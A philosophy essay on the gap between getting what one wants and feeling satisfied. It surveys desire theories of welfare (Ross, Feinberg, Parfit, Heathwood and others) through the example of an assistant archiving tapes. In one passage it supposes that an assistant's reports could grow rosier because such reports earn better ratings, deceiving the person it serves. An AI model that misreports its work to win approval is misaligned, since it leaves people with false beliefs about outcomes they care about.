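# Satisfied desires, felt satisfaction and the incentive to deceive

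## Getting what one wants and feeling that one has

Philosophers usually call a desire satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be. In everyday speech, "satisfied" more often describes a person who is pleased, has stopped worrying, or rates a service highly. The two kinds of satisfaction usually occur together. When only one occurs, the difference matters to the theory of welfare, which asks what makes a life go well for the person living it, and to anyone who judges work by asking people whether they are happy with it.

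Suppose Mara's late father left boxes of tapes, recorded over many years, of himself singing and playing. Tape decays, and Mara wants the recordings preserved. She wants this for its own sake, not so that she can sell them or feel like a good daughter. She lacks the equipment and the time, so she asks an assistant to copy the tapes and deposit the copies with an archive. Some months later the assistant writes that the work is finished. Mara feels content when she reads the message, and she later ticks the top box on a satisfaction form.

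Four separate things may be true here. The recordings may survive in good order (*desire satisfaction*) or not (*desire frustration*), whatever Mara knows or feels. She may believe, truly or falsely, that they survive (*believed satisfaction*). She may feel the pleasure or relief that such a belief tends to bring (*felt satisfaction*). And she may say she is satisfied or tick a box saying so (*reported satisfaction*). When all goes well, each leads to the next. The tapes are safe, so the message is true, and Mara believes it, feels better and says so. But any of these steps can fail, and the most consequential failure is in the step from the fact to the belief.

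| | Mara believes the recordings survive | Mara believes they are lost |
|---|---|---|
| **They survive** | She has what she wants and is at peace about it. If she asks the archive for a tape, she will hear her father. | She has what she wants and grieves over a loss that never happened. She may blame the assistant, or herself for not doing the job. |
| **They are lost** | She is just as much at peace, and nothing in her day tells her otherwise. The calm lasts as long as she does not check. | She lacks what she wants, knows it, and grieves with good reason. |

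Mara's feelings vary by column and the fate of the tapes varies by row, so her inner life can be exactly the same throughout the left-hand column. She may also have no opinion, as in the months before the message comes. Her desire is then already satisfied or frustrated, but she feels only suspense or does not think about it.

### Wanting a state of affairs

A desire is directed at a state of affairs, such as *that the recordings survive*, which philosophers write as *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, to find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and to keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. On the most widely held account, to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p*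 about, as Mara does when she hands the job to an assistant. On a rival account, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p* and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*. Others hold that *p* must appear good to the person, or that her attention must keep returning to the reasons for it.

On all of these accounts, Mara desires that the recordings survive, not that she believe they do. This is true even of the pleasure account, which ties her pleasure to how things seem to her. On that account, a convincing lie would please her as much as the truth, but she would still want the recordings themselves to survive.

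We want some things only as a means to others. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains solely because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Her desire for snow was *instrumental*. An *intrinsic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and philosophers who tie welfare to desire usually count only these, often without much argument. Heathwood sees a difficulty with this restriction. A father who longs to see straight As on his son's report card seems better off when they arrive, even if he wants them only for what they lead to. Mara's case avoids the difficulty because her desire is intrinsic. If she had wanted the recordings preserved only so that a record label could reissue them, and the label had then folded, their survival would have done her no good, as with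 the skier's snow.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) describes the simplest form of the *desire theory of welfare*, on which how well off a person is depends on the extent to which her desires are satisfied. Most defenders of the theory add that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction benefits her and the more its frustration harms her. One argument for the theory, which Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, is that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things to which she is, and always will be, completely indifferent.

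"Satisfied" here means only that the desired state of affairs occurs. Heathwood says explicitly that, on the standard forms of the theory, the person need not know about it or feel anything. So as far as this desire goes, Mara does equally well in both cells of the top row, including the one where she mourns tapes that are safe in an archive.

On this theory, Mara can still be worse off overall in the top right-hand cell than in the top left, even though the survival of the tapes is in itself good for her in both. She presumably also wants not to suffer, and her mistaken grief frustrates that desire every day it lasts. Similarly, she may benefit from her false contentment in the bottom left-hand cell, since people want to be content, but she gets no benefit there from her desire about the recordings.

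### Ross and Feinberg on two kinds of satisfaction

The double meaning of "satisfaction" has long misled people. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross addressed it in *Moral Goodness*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), while answering an argument that people can desire only states of themselves. In the argument, a mother says she wants her child to be happy. If she really wanted that, the child's happiness alone should satisfy her. But she is unsatisfied when the child is happy and she does not know or think so, and satisfied when the child is unhappy but she thinks it happy. The argument's conclusion is that she wants her own confidence that the child is happy.

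These are the two mismatched cells of Mara's table. Ross accepts the facts about both but rejects the inference. For a desire to be fulfilled, he says, is just for the thing desired to come into existence. The desirer's satisfaction is "a new mental experience" that arises when she is confident that her desire has been fulfilled, whether or not it has. Her opinion causes her contentment, but that is no evidence that she wanted the contentment or the opinion.

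In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg adopted the distinction, crediting Ross, but changed the wording. Ross distinguished the fulfilment of a desire from the satisfaction of a *person*, while Feinberg speaks of want-fulfilment and want-satisfaction, so that both terms apply to the want. This small change is rather unfortunate, because philosophers now commonly say "desire satisfaction" for what Ross called fulfilment. (Heathwood gives "desire satisfactionism" as another name for the desire-fulfillment theory.) "Frustration" is also ambiguous. Feinberg reserves the word for the unpleasant experience of believing that one's desire has been thwarted, but in the current sense a desire is frustrated if its object does not obtain, whatever the person feels. Ross's fulfilment, then, is desire satisfaction, and his satisfaction of the person is felt satisfaction.

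Feinberg describes more ways than Ross does in which people can get what they want without feeling satisfied, or feel satisfied without getting it. Some people get what they wanted and are disappointed, usually because the desire was rash or their expectations were unrealistic. Others regret nothing but feel only fatigue or blankness, and he suggests that some are like that by temperament. Conversely, a false belief can produce the full feeling of satisfaction, and drugs or hypnosis can produce something like it that has no connection with any prior want. Likewise, a placid or stoical person may suffer a real defeat without pain, and someone whose wants have all been met may be wretched because of a false belief. So even a true belief that a desire has been fulfilled doesn't guarantee the feeling of satisfaction. Mara, for example, might learn that the tapes are safe and feel only tired.

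Feinberg concludes from this that benefit and harm to a person's interests are better defined by whether her well-considered wants are fulfilled than by how she feels. He uses "interest" more narrowly than "desire", to mean roughly a stable, deep-rooted want that gives her a personal stake in the outcome. He gives the example of a man who spends thirty years building up an institution devoted to his ideals. A month before the man's death, the institution collapses and he is disgraced. His friends hide or misrepresent the facts to spare him, and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it would not be very controversial to say that this man's interests have suffered grievous harm. Many readers will agree, though agreement about one case does not establish a general theory.

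Feinberg also argues that people feel satisfied only because they think their desires have been fulfilled. If Mara valued the tapes' safety only as a means to a pleasant state of mind, the news that they were safe would give her nothing to be pleased about, and the pleasant state could never come. This seems right about her motives, and it supports Ross, but it proves less about her welfare than Feinberg needs. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people can grant that Mara must care about the tapes themselves before news of them can please her, and still maintain that the pleasure is what does her good.

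Feinberg also qualifies his claim that most people would rather get what they want even if it brings them no joy. Derek Parfit had pointed out to him that the claim is less clear when people confidently expect that getting what they want will disappoint them.

### Desires for experiences

For some desires, fact and feeling do coincide, and Ross thought hunger was one of them. He argued that if an anaesthetic took away both the gnawing discomfort and the pleasure of chewing and swallowing, eating would not attract a hungry man, except for some further purpose such as keeping fit. The man wants relief from one experience and the enjoyment of another, and having an experience is very nearly the same as being aware of it. If a trick makes his discomfort vanish, he is not deceived about his relief, because he really has it.

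Whether a desire is of this kind depends on what *p* is. Suppose Mara's brother wants a pleasant evening of old songs. A good imitation of their father's voice would satisfy that desire. If he wants to hear their father, the imitation gives him the same evening but leaves his desire unsatisfied.

Many desires come in pairs. Ross remarks that a mother wants her child to be happy and also wants the happiness she will get from seeing it. Mara very likely wants the tapes preserved and also wants the comfort of thinking the matter settled. A false message from the assistant satisfies her desire for comfort, but saying that she therefore got what she wanted would be a poor defence of the message, because her desire about the tapes is separate and she still has it.

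### Asking people

Other people cannot inspect Mara's contentment, so they have to ask her about it. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* gives the standard question in the social sciences as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" The respondent picks a number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Answering generally takes 30 seconds or less. Measuring feelings in detail takes much more work. In the Day Reconstruction Method, participants spend about 40 minutes dividing the previous day into episodes and scoring each one. Shops, employers and websites ask narrower questions about a purchase or a piece of work and collect the answers as stars, scores or thumbs-up clicks.

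Plant insists that a life-satisfaction score records a judgement, not a feeling, although researchers often call it "happiness". He gives the example of a struggling artist who is poor, constantly rejected and miserable, but who judges that his life is going better than it would if he became an accountant. The artist could honestly give a high score even on a bad day.

A report depends on one more step than a belief does. Mara's tick is evidence about the tapes only if what happened to them shaped her belief and her belief then shaped her tick. The second step can fail even when the first succeeds, because she may be in a hurry, fond of the assistant, or unsure whether the form is about the result or the courtesy of the service. She might think the copies poor and tick the top box to save the assistant trouble, or think them perfect and take off a point because they came late. The life-satisfaction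 question is even less sensitive to the tapes, since hundreds of other things bear on her answer, and losing all the recordings might not move it from an 8 to a 7.

Plant rejects the theory that welfare *consists* in life satisfaction, but still thinks it is worth asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, because the question is cheap to ask, lets people judge their lives by their own standards, and probably tracks welfare roughly, whatever welfare turns out to be. These are decent reasons when a survey's organisers gain nothing from a high score, but they are weaker when the one who did the work also benefits from the answer.

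### Minds, worlds and scores

Two families of theory differ over the two Maras in the left-hand column, who have the same thoughts and feelings. On a *mental-state theory*, welfare depends only on what goes on in the person's mind, so the two must be equally well off. Hedonism, which identifies welfare with pleasure, is the classic example. The life-satisfaction theory is another, since a judgement is a mental state, and so is Chris Heathwood's subjective desire satisfactionism, on which believing that one has what one wants is enough. On a *state-of-the-world theory*, welfare depends at least partly on the world outside the mind. The simplest desire theory is one, because it takes both Mara's desire and the actual tapes to make her better off.

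The word "subjective" is a poor guide to the division because, as Plant finds, it has several meanings in the literature. One is that welfare consists entirely in mental states. Another is that attitudes such as wanting or liking play an important part in welfare. The simplest desire theory is subjective in the second sense but not the first.

An *agent* is whoever does the work, whether a person, a firm or a machine. Its *objective* is the quantity used to score its conduct, which selection or training pushes it to increase. The *evaluator* is the person whose belief or report supplies the score. If Mara keeps employing whichever assistant she rates highest, her rating is the objective and she is the evaluator, even if every assistant she has employed cared deeply about old tapes.

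*Deception* means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. An assistant who once reports success because the copying machine wrongly displayed "complete" has misinformed Mara but not deceived her. The friends of Feinberg's dying man did deceive him, though they did it out of kindness. Deception also doesn't require a conscious plan. An assistant's messages might grow rosier over the years because the rosy ones earned better ratings. If Mara now regularly has false beliefs about her tapes as a result, the assistant has deceived her, even if the assistant never thought about what she would believe.

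## Parfit's stranger and satisfactions nobody learns of

On the simplest desire theory, which Derek Parfit calls the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory, every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, so the survival of the tapes benefits Mara even if she never finds out about it. The best-known objection comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in an appendix on what makes someone's life go best. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing about it. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

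Philosophers usually call the case "the stranger on the train", although the appendix mentions no train. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, traces the train to an earlier part of Parfit's book. There, Parfit used the meeting to make a different point, that we can want something to happen whether or not we go on wanting it.

The argument has three premises:

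1. On the unrestricted theory, every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it.
2. The stranger's recovery satisfies my desire that he recover.
3. His recovery does not benefit me.

So the unrestricted theory is false. Since the first premise only states the theory, a defender has to deny the second or the third. They could deny the second by saying that a desire is satisfied only if the person still has it when the desired thing happens, and Parfit may have forgotten the stranger by then. But we can add to the story that he keeps hoping.

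*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) quotes another example, from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that avoids the question of timing. A fan of prime numbers hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it is. On the unrestricted theory, he is better off for this. Kagan calls that absurd, because the number of atoms has nothing to do with the quality of the fan's life.

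Most writers rest the third premise on intuition, but Kagan has suggested a reason for it, which Lukas (2010) discusses in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*. Two universes could differ by one distant atom, so that the number of atoms is prime in only one of them. The fan has the same body and the same mind in both. Kagan finds it overwhelmingly plausible that nothing can benefit a person without changing the person, though he concedes that he has no argument for this. Lukas replies that welfare depends on how good someone's *life* is for him, and a life includes more than a body and a mind. That a man lives in St. Louis is a fact about his life, and a thorough biographer would mention it, along with what he wanted and whether he got it.

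This reply shows that we needn't accept Kagan's principle, but it gives us less reason to think the atoms matter. If a man's hope about the atoms came true without his knowing, his biography would not need to mention it.

### Losses nobody notices

If Kagan's principle were right, nobody could be harmed without a change in their body or mind. James Griffin, who raised Parfit's worry at about the same time, did not accept that conclusion. In the passage Heathwood quotes, Griffin says that if you cheat him out of an inheritance he never expected, he could be worse off without knowing it. He objects only to counting things that "do not affect my life in any way at all".

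The inheritance case is weaker evidence than it looks. The cheated heir may have a smaller house and fewer holidays than he would have had, and even someone who thinks that only experiences matter can count that as a loss. The heir also never expected the money and may never have formed a desire for it.

Lukas takes a cleaner case from Feinberg's *Harm to Others*. Someone spreads a libel about me among people whose good opinion I covet, and I never find out. My days may go on exactly as before. Feinberg still thinks the libel harms my interest in a good reputation, which he distinguishes from my interest in avoiding hurt feelings, embarrassment and loss of income. Many people find this more convincing than the idea that the stranger's recovery benefits me, and a theory has to account for both reactions.

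### Separating ignorance from remoteness

I never learn of the stranger's recovery, and it has nothing to do with my life. Either fact could explain why the recovery seems to do me no good, so we can't tell from this case alone which one matters. Forrester makes this point in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) and tries to separate the two.

Suppose first that I later hear of the recovery. Forrester thinks that I then become better off, though the stranger is as remote from my life as before, and that the fan of primes would too if he learned that his hope was true. If so, remoteness does not prevent a satisfied desire from making someone better off. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, has the opposite intuition. It does not seem to Barrett that the satisfaction of this desire makes me better off, even if I have hoped for the stranger's recovery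 ever since we met and someone tells me of it as soon as it happens.

Forrester appeals to the relief I would feel at the good news, but relief is good for me on almost any theory, and it could account for the whole improvement. A better test would be news that brings knowledge without pleasure, and von Kriegstein (2018) describes such a case in *Scales for Scope*. He wishes for peace in Ukraine but doesn't intend to do anything about it. When he hears that peace has come, he soberly thinks it is a good thing but feels no happiness, and he judges that he is no better off. If he is right, knowing about a remote satisfaction is not enough to make it a benefit.

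Suppose instead that the satisfied desire is close to the person's life but he never learns of it. Forrester's example is an author under a repressive regime who has worked for years on a manuscript and wants nothing more than for others in his field to read it. A confidant smuggles it abroad and publishes it. It is very well received, but the author never finds out. Forrester expects people who think Parfit doesn't benefit from the stranger's recovery to say that the author is not well off either. Forrester's proposed explanation for both cases is that neither man knows his desire has been satisfied.

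But "not well off" is ambiguous. The author lives under a repressive regime and may think his life's work has come to nothing, so he could easily be badly off overall even if the book's success does him some good. The question is whether he is any better off than he would have been if the confidant had thrown the manuscript into a river. Many people will say he is. Von Kriegstein, for one, thinks most people would count an author's desire for her books to be appreciated as relevant to her welfare, at least if readers appreciate them while she is alive.

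The author differs from Parfit in another respect, because he worked for what he wanted. Von Kriegstein varies the stranger case to bring this out. In every version I want the stranger to recover, and he does:

| What else happens | Von Kriegstein's verdict |
|---|---|
| I never think of him again. | No benefit to me |
| I read of his recovery in the local news and am mildly pleased. | Some benefit |
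| I never learn of it, but I had secretly given money towards his medical bills. | Some benefit |
| I never learn of it, but I had started a research foundation to find a cure and given it most of my time. | More benefit |
| I started the foundation, and I learn of his recovery from its records and am elated. | A great deal of benefit |

If these verdicts are right, the recovery can matter to my welfare because I find out about it or because I helped to bring it about. Not everyone will agree about the secret donor, but his case shows that what a person has done can affect our judgement without any change in what he knows.

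### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit's own remedy was to count only desires about one's own life. He called the result the Success Theory and admitted that what it excludes may be unclear. On this theory, Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery is about the stranger, so its satisfaction doesn't make Parfit's life go better. Parfit allows that a desire can be about a person's own life even if its satisfaction depends on what happens after that person's death.

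Mark Overvold had proposed a more exact test in 1980, while working on a different problem, self-sacrifice. Suppose a father gives up his life so that his children may prosper, which he wants more than anything else. A theory that counts every desire seems to imply that he did what was best for himself and sacrificed nothing. Overvold therefore counted a desire only if the desired state of affairs could not hold at a time when the person did not exist. The children can prosper without their father, and the stranger can recover without Parfit, so neither desire counts.

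This test excludes too much. As von Kriegstein points out, a writer's desire that people appreciate her books fails it, because people can appreciate them after she dies. Overvold could split the desire in two and count only her wish for appreciation *during her lifetime*, but that is a somewhat artificial way of describing what writers want. Mara's desire also fails the test, since the tapes could outlast her. Heathwood objects to both Parfit's and Overvold's restrictions, arguing that many people care as much about whether their team wins as about many things in their own lives. Any hedonist would count the pleasure they take in a victory, and he sees no reason why a desire theorist shouldn't count the satisfied desire.

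The test also admits too many desires. I can want to live in a universe with an even number of stars. I can do that only if I exist, so the desire passes. Lukas raises the same objection to the Success Theory. Suppose Parfit wants *to live a life in a world where the stranger recovers*. This desire is about his own life, but nobody who thought the original desire irrelevant will think the new wording helps. Lukas concedes that this may look like a verbal trick, but he thinks defenders of the restriction have to say what is wrong with it. This seems fair, since the restriction depends entirely on the word "about".

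A more general reason to doubt that the object of a desire can settle the matter comes from Dale Dorsey. Von Kriegstein quotes his example of someone who wants to spend his life travelling to the world's poorest villages to vaccinate children. For one person, the success of his life depends on this goal. Another may want the same thing but regard it as a sacrifice he makes for moral reasons.

### Wanting something for one's own sake

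Barrett thinks such people differ in *for whose sake* they want it. Philosophers usually describe a desire as a relation between an agent, a state of affairs and a strength. He adds a fourth term, the target, and writes D(A, x, s, t), meaning that agent A desires that x, with strength s, for the sake of t. A father may want his daughter to win a prestigious award for her sake or for his own. The father, the award and the strength of the desire can be the same in both cases, so the usual three terms can't distinguish them.

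Barrett argues that two desires can have different targets even when neither is instrumental. If a friend's child is in danger, I can want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for my friend's sake, or for nobody's sake in particular. Barrett uses this point to answer the suggestion that the selfish father wants the award only as a means to the warm glow of parental success.

On his theory, something is good for me to the extent that I want it intrinsically and for my own sake. I want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so his recovery does not benefit me. Overvold's father can make a real sacrifice, because he mainly wants his children to prosper for their sake. The theory has no condition about knowledge, so hearing the news makes no difference. Barrett leaves open whether to add such a condition for other reasons.

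"For one's own sake" is easy to confuse with "for its own sake". Mara wants the recordings preserved for its own sake, but that leaves open whether she wants it for her father's sake, for her own, or for that of grandchildren who never met him. On Barrett's theory, if she wants it purely for her father's sake, the survival of the tapes does nothing for her welfare, even if she listens to them every Sunday. (Her enjoyment of them might.)

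Parents are the hard case for this view. Von Kriegstein, criticising a similar, older proposal by Wayne Sumner, says it would be a mistake to think that a child's prospering benefits a parent only if the parent favours it for the parent's own sake. Barrett replies in effect that most parents want their child to prosper for their own sake as well as the child's, and he considers this kind of desire a remarkable feature of close relationships. This is plausible for most parents, but we could easily credit people with the extra desire wherever we already feel that they benefit, and then the theory would add nothing to our intuitions.

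Barrett has an answer to the charge of outright circularity, which says that wanting something for someone's sake just means wanting it because it is good for them. He describes a parent whose grown child is living very well but wickedly, and who tells the child so. The parent wants the child to be virtuous, for the child's own sake, even if it makes him worse off. So wanting something for a person's sake is different from thinking that it would raise his welfare.

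Suppose I want the stranger to recover for *my* own sake. Barrett says that whether his recovery benefits me depends on how we fill in the story. If I felt a deep kinship with him, a sort of platonic love at first sight, it no longer seems odd that his recovery should benefit me. Without such a story, the desire is merely bizarre, like wanting to have exactly 92 friends. Barrett says that every desire theorist already has to deal with pointless desires, so this is no special problem for his view. That is true, but his solution is incomplete until somebody solves the problem of pointless desires.

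### Warm desires and committed ones

Other proposals concern how a person wants something. Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, we want whatever we are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, we want only what genuinely appeals to us. For example, a man might long for a walk in the country but reluctantly go to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. He wants to make the visit only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction is relevant to welfare.

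Heathwood takes a similar example to the desire that the number of atoms in the universe be prime from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she hears another visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would choose this over almost anything else she wants that day, and her desire is satisfied. But her day is no better than if she had never heard the remark. Heathwood thinks this is because the danger is too unlikely to stir any feeling in her.

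This works for Lois but not for the stranger, because Parfit's sympathy is warm and his desire is strong. Kagan's fan is presumably enthusiastic about prime numbers as well. Heathwood says in a note that his answer to the stranger case does not depend on the distinction. That answer is his separate theory that welfare consists in believing that one has what one wants. He also accepts a drawback of the restriction, which is that a being that pursued its aims efficiently but without any feeling would gain nothing by achieving them.

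Von Kriegstein stops trying to separate relevant from irrelevant desires. He argues that we need a scale anyway to say how much each satisfied desire benefits a person, and that the irrelevant desires may simply be those that score zero. He uses two scales. If the person does not yet believe that the desired event has happened, the benefit depends on their commitment, meaning what they do or have resolved to do to bring it about. If they believe that it has happened, the benefit depends on how much pleasure they feel about it. On either scale, the event must really happen. Parfit neither helps the stranger nor resolves to help, and he never hears of the recovery, so his desire scores zero.

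Neither scale measures how strongly a person prefers something. Von Kriegstein takes more pleasure in Germany's victory in the 2014 football World Cup than in the rise in human life expectancy over the past century, though he would choose longer lives if he could have only one of the two. His account of the self-sacrificing father is also gentler than Overvold's. The success of the sacrifice is good for the father, who was deeply committed to it, but he gives up all his other projects and pleasures, which may well have been worth more to him.

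These scales work least well for people who care but can do nothing. Von Kriegstein considers a friend with an incurable disease. Because you know that you can't help, you are less committed to her recovery than to buying a pair of jeans next week. He answers that your distress about her illness already shows how much she matters to your welfare. But suppose that she moves abroad and unexpectedly recovers, and you never hear about it. It is hard to believe that her recovery does you no good, while the recovery of a stranger to whose medical bills you once gave a little money does you some, as these scales imply.

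### Accepting the benefit

Lukas denies the third premise. He holds that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit and tries to explain why it seems not to be. Each of us has perhaps millions of desires over a lifetime, and most of the intense ones concern our own bodies, work, families and friends. One wish about a man we met for a few minutes counts for very little against all of these. We notice that satisfying it would make almost no difference to how our lives go, and we mistakenly conclude that it would make none.

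He thinks a small absurdity is worth accepting to keep the theory broad. Suppose I won the school ping-pong championship years ago and now suspect that someone rigged it in my favour. I hope it was fair. Whether it was seems to matter to my life, even though it is all in the past and I may never find out. The unrestricted theory explains this without any additions.

Lukas also doubts that it would matter if the recovery were one of Parfit's central aims. He imagines Parfit encouraging the stranger, enrolling in medical school to help him, and then choking to death. Years later the stranger remembers the kind words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Parfit has achieved his aim, but Lukas sees no reason why someone who denied that the recovery benefited Parfit in the original case should accept that it does here. Defenders of commitment will see a reason,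 since Parfit's own act led to the recovery. Parfit's death before the recovery also confounds the test, because many people doubt that anything can benefit the dead.

The explanation that people round a small benefit down to nothing has a gap. Lukas asks us to suppose that Parfit's desire is rather mild, but Parfit said that he *strongly* wanted the stranger to recover, and on Lukas's theory a strong desire brings a considerable benefit. We can also imagine that Kagan's fan cares more about the number of atoms being prime than about his marriage. The theory then implies that he benefits greatly if the number is prime. Most people will still say that it does nothing for him, and they can't be rounding down a small benefit. Yu, whom Forrester discusses, also accepts the benefit but thinks that a frustrated wish to *know* offsets much of it. That solves the problem only for people who want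 to know badly enough.

### What the stranger shows about knowledge

The proposals differ far less on the original case than on its variants. The table shows whether the satisfied desire itself benefits the person under each proposal.

| Which satisfied desires benefit a person? | The stranger recovers and I never hear | The stranger recovers and I hear and am glad | The author's book succeeds and he never hears |
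|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those about one's own life (Parfit) | No | No | Yes |
| Those whose object requires one to exist (Overvold) | No | No | Only if he wants readers *in his lifetime* |
| Those one has for one's own sake | No | No | Yes, if he wants success for his own sake |
| Those whose object genuinely appeals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each in proportion to commitment or pleasure | No | Somewhat | Yes |
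| Those one knows to be satisfied | No | Yes | No |

Five of the seven answers give Parfit's verdict on the stranger, and only one of the five mentions knowledge. So his verdict is a reason to doubt the unrestricted theory, but very little reason to think that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if they know it has been satisfied. The author's case is better evidence because a knowledge requirement gives a different answer there from most of its rivals, though people also disagree about that case.

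Unknown harms do not refute the knowledge requirement either. Someone who knows he has a good reputation knows that his desire for one is satisfied. Once the libel spreads, his belief is false, so he loses that knowledge, and the benefit with it, without noticing. A defender of the requirement can therefore agree with Feinberg that the libel leaves its victim worse off. The unexpected inheritance is different, because the heir had no such knowledge to lose. The defender would have to explain that harm by what the money would have brought the heir.

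Mara's case is a better test than the stranger's. The tapes hold her father's voice, she took steps to save them, and she very likely wants them partly for her own sake. If their survival did nothing for her, neither remoteness nor indifference could explain it. Her grief complicates the case in which she thinks the tapes are lost. The months before any message comes avoid this problem, because she has no opinion about whether the tapes survived and hardly thinks about them. The tapes are either already safe in the archive or burned in the assistant's car. If she is better off when they are safe, a satisfied desire can benefit someone who does not know it is satisfied. If she isn't, the most likely explanation is that she doesn't know they are safe.

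## Heathwood's theory that believing is enough

According to Chris Heathwood's *subjective desire satisfactionism* (SDS), welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. During her months of waiting, Mara has no belief about whether the tapes are safe, so on this theory neither their survival nor their loss affects how well off she is. Once she believes that they are safe, she benefits, and she benefits just as much if she is wrong.

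### The theory and a worked example

A *subjective desire satisfaction* occurs when a person wants something for its own sake and, at the same time, believes that it obtains. In a *subjective desire frustration*, she wants it and believes that it does not obtain. The theory has five clauses:

1. Every subjective desire satisfaction is good in itself for the person who has it.
2. Every subjective desire frustration is bad in itself for that person.
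3. The value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire.
4. The value of a frustration equals minus the intensity of the desire.
5. The value of a life, for the person who lives it, is the sum of all these values.

Let *d* be the intensity of a desire. Let *b* be +1 if the person believes she has what she wants, −1 if she believes she hasn't, and 0 if she has no opinion. Her welfare is then the sum of *b* × *d* over all her desires. Suppose four things are on Mara's mind one evening:

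| What Mara wants | Intensity | What she believes | The truth | Value on SDS | Value on the simplest desire theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recordings survive | 8 | They do | They burned | +8 | −8 |
| Her brother has forgiven her | 5 | He hasn't | He has | −5 | +5 |
| Her neighbour's operation went well | 3 | No opinion | It did | 0 | +3 |
| Rain is falling on her garden | 2 | It is | It is | +2 | +2 |
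| **Total** | | | | **+5** | **+2** |

The truth about the tapes does not affect her SDS total. On SDS, the fire that destroyed them did not make her worse off, but if the archive now calls to tell her that they are gone, her total falls by 16, from +5 to −11.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Heathwood (2005) explains why he counts only desires and beliefs that are before the person's mind. Each of us is always disposed to want not to be killed by a meteor in the next three seconds, and to believe that we won't be. If such dispositions counted, everyone would have an endless supply of satisfactions, and it would be hard to explain how two lives could differ in welfare. He accepts that you become slightly better off if someone gets you to think about the meteor, because it is a happy thought that something you want is true.

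A satisfaction is also worth more the longer it lasts. Suppose the archive's catalogue wrongly lists Mara's tapes as received, and she thinks about them contentedly on 300 evenings before learning the truth. She then grieves on 100 evenings. If each evening counts as one unit of time, the tapes contribute 2,400 − 800 = +1,600 to her life. If the catalogue had been accurate from the start and she had grieved for the same 100 evenings, they would have contributed −800, so the mistake benefited her even though she discovered it.

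Some of the theory's other results are easier to accept. Suppose a man wants, for most of his life, to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party he comes to want easy listening instead. A theory that counts past desires seems to imply that rock and roll would be better for him. SDS requires the desire and the belief to occur together, so he benefits more from easy listening. He also benefited in the earlier years from expecting the party he then wanted. Similarly, SDS implies that it is good for someone to believe that her body will be buried as she wishes, but that nothing after her death can change how well her life went.

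### From awareness to mere belief

SDS gives Parfit's verdict on the stranger, whose recovery does nothing for Parfit because he doesn't believe it has happened. But suppose the stranger dies, and a nurse who has confused two patients writes to tell Parfit that the stranger has recovered. If Parfit still wants the recovery, SDS implies that he gains exactly as much from this letter as from a true one, and his original case gives us no reason to believe that.

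Heathwood first proposes to count a desire satisfaction only if the person is *aware* that the desire is satisfied. A few pages later, the theory requires only that she *believe* it. The conditions for a benefit are different:

- **The simplest desire theory:** she wants *p*, and *p* is true.
- **With awareness added:** she wants *p*, *p* is true, and she is aware that *p*.
- **SDS:** she wants *p*, and she believes that *p*.

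Requiring awareness as well as truth rules out some of the benefits that the simplest theory recognises. SDS rules those out too, but it also recognises benefits where no desire has been satisfied. Heathwood acknowledges the change of wording in a note. He is more open about it in his dissertation, where he writes that the awareness condition is enough to deal with remote desires and then proposes "a more extreme revision".

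So he needs a separate argument for dropping the requirement that the belief be true. In his dissertation, he appeals to the old saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Heathwood can't see how an event could harm someone if it makes no difference to anything she experiences. If her experience improves because she comes to believe that the world is as she wants it, he thinks that is enough for her to benefit. This will persuade people who already think that welfare depends only on the mind, but others will ask why they should accept it. Heathwood concedes that his desire theory is "made for hedonist intuitions".

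Some desire theorists deny that SDS is a desire theory. Forrester objects in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* that desire theorists all hold that satisfied desires make us well off, whereas SDS doesn't require a desire to be satisfied. Heathwood points out that many accepted desire theories don't require this either. On an *ideal* desire theory, a person benefits from getting what she would want if she were fully informed, so she can benefit even if none of her actual desires is satisfied. That seems a fair defence of calling SDS a desire theory, but it doesn't make false beliefs any more valuable.

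### Pleasure as wanting and believing

Heathwood also argues for SDS on the grounds that hedonists and desire theorists both arrive at it if they improve their theories far enough. Hedonists value pleasure and desire theorists value getting what one wants, but his account of what pleasure is explains why they converge.

Heathwood distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as those a massage produces, from *attitudinal pleasure*, which is being pleased *that* something is the case. Someone can be pleased that her house is quiet at last without having any particular sensation. He thinks hedonists should measure welfare by attitudinal pleasure. Otherwise they would have to say that a person who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations, and gets it, isn't very well off, even though she is perfectly satisfied with her life. The improved hedonism has the same five clauses as SDS, with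 "pleasure" in place of "subjective desire satisfaction".

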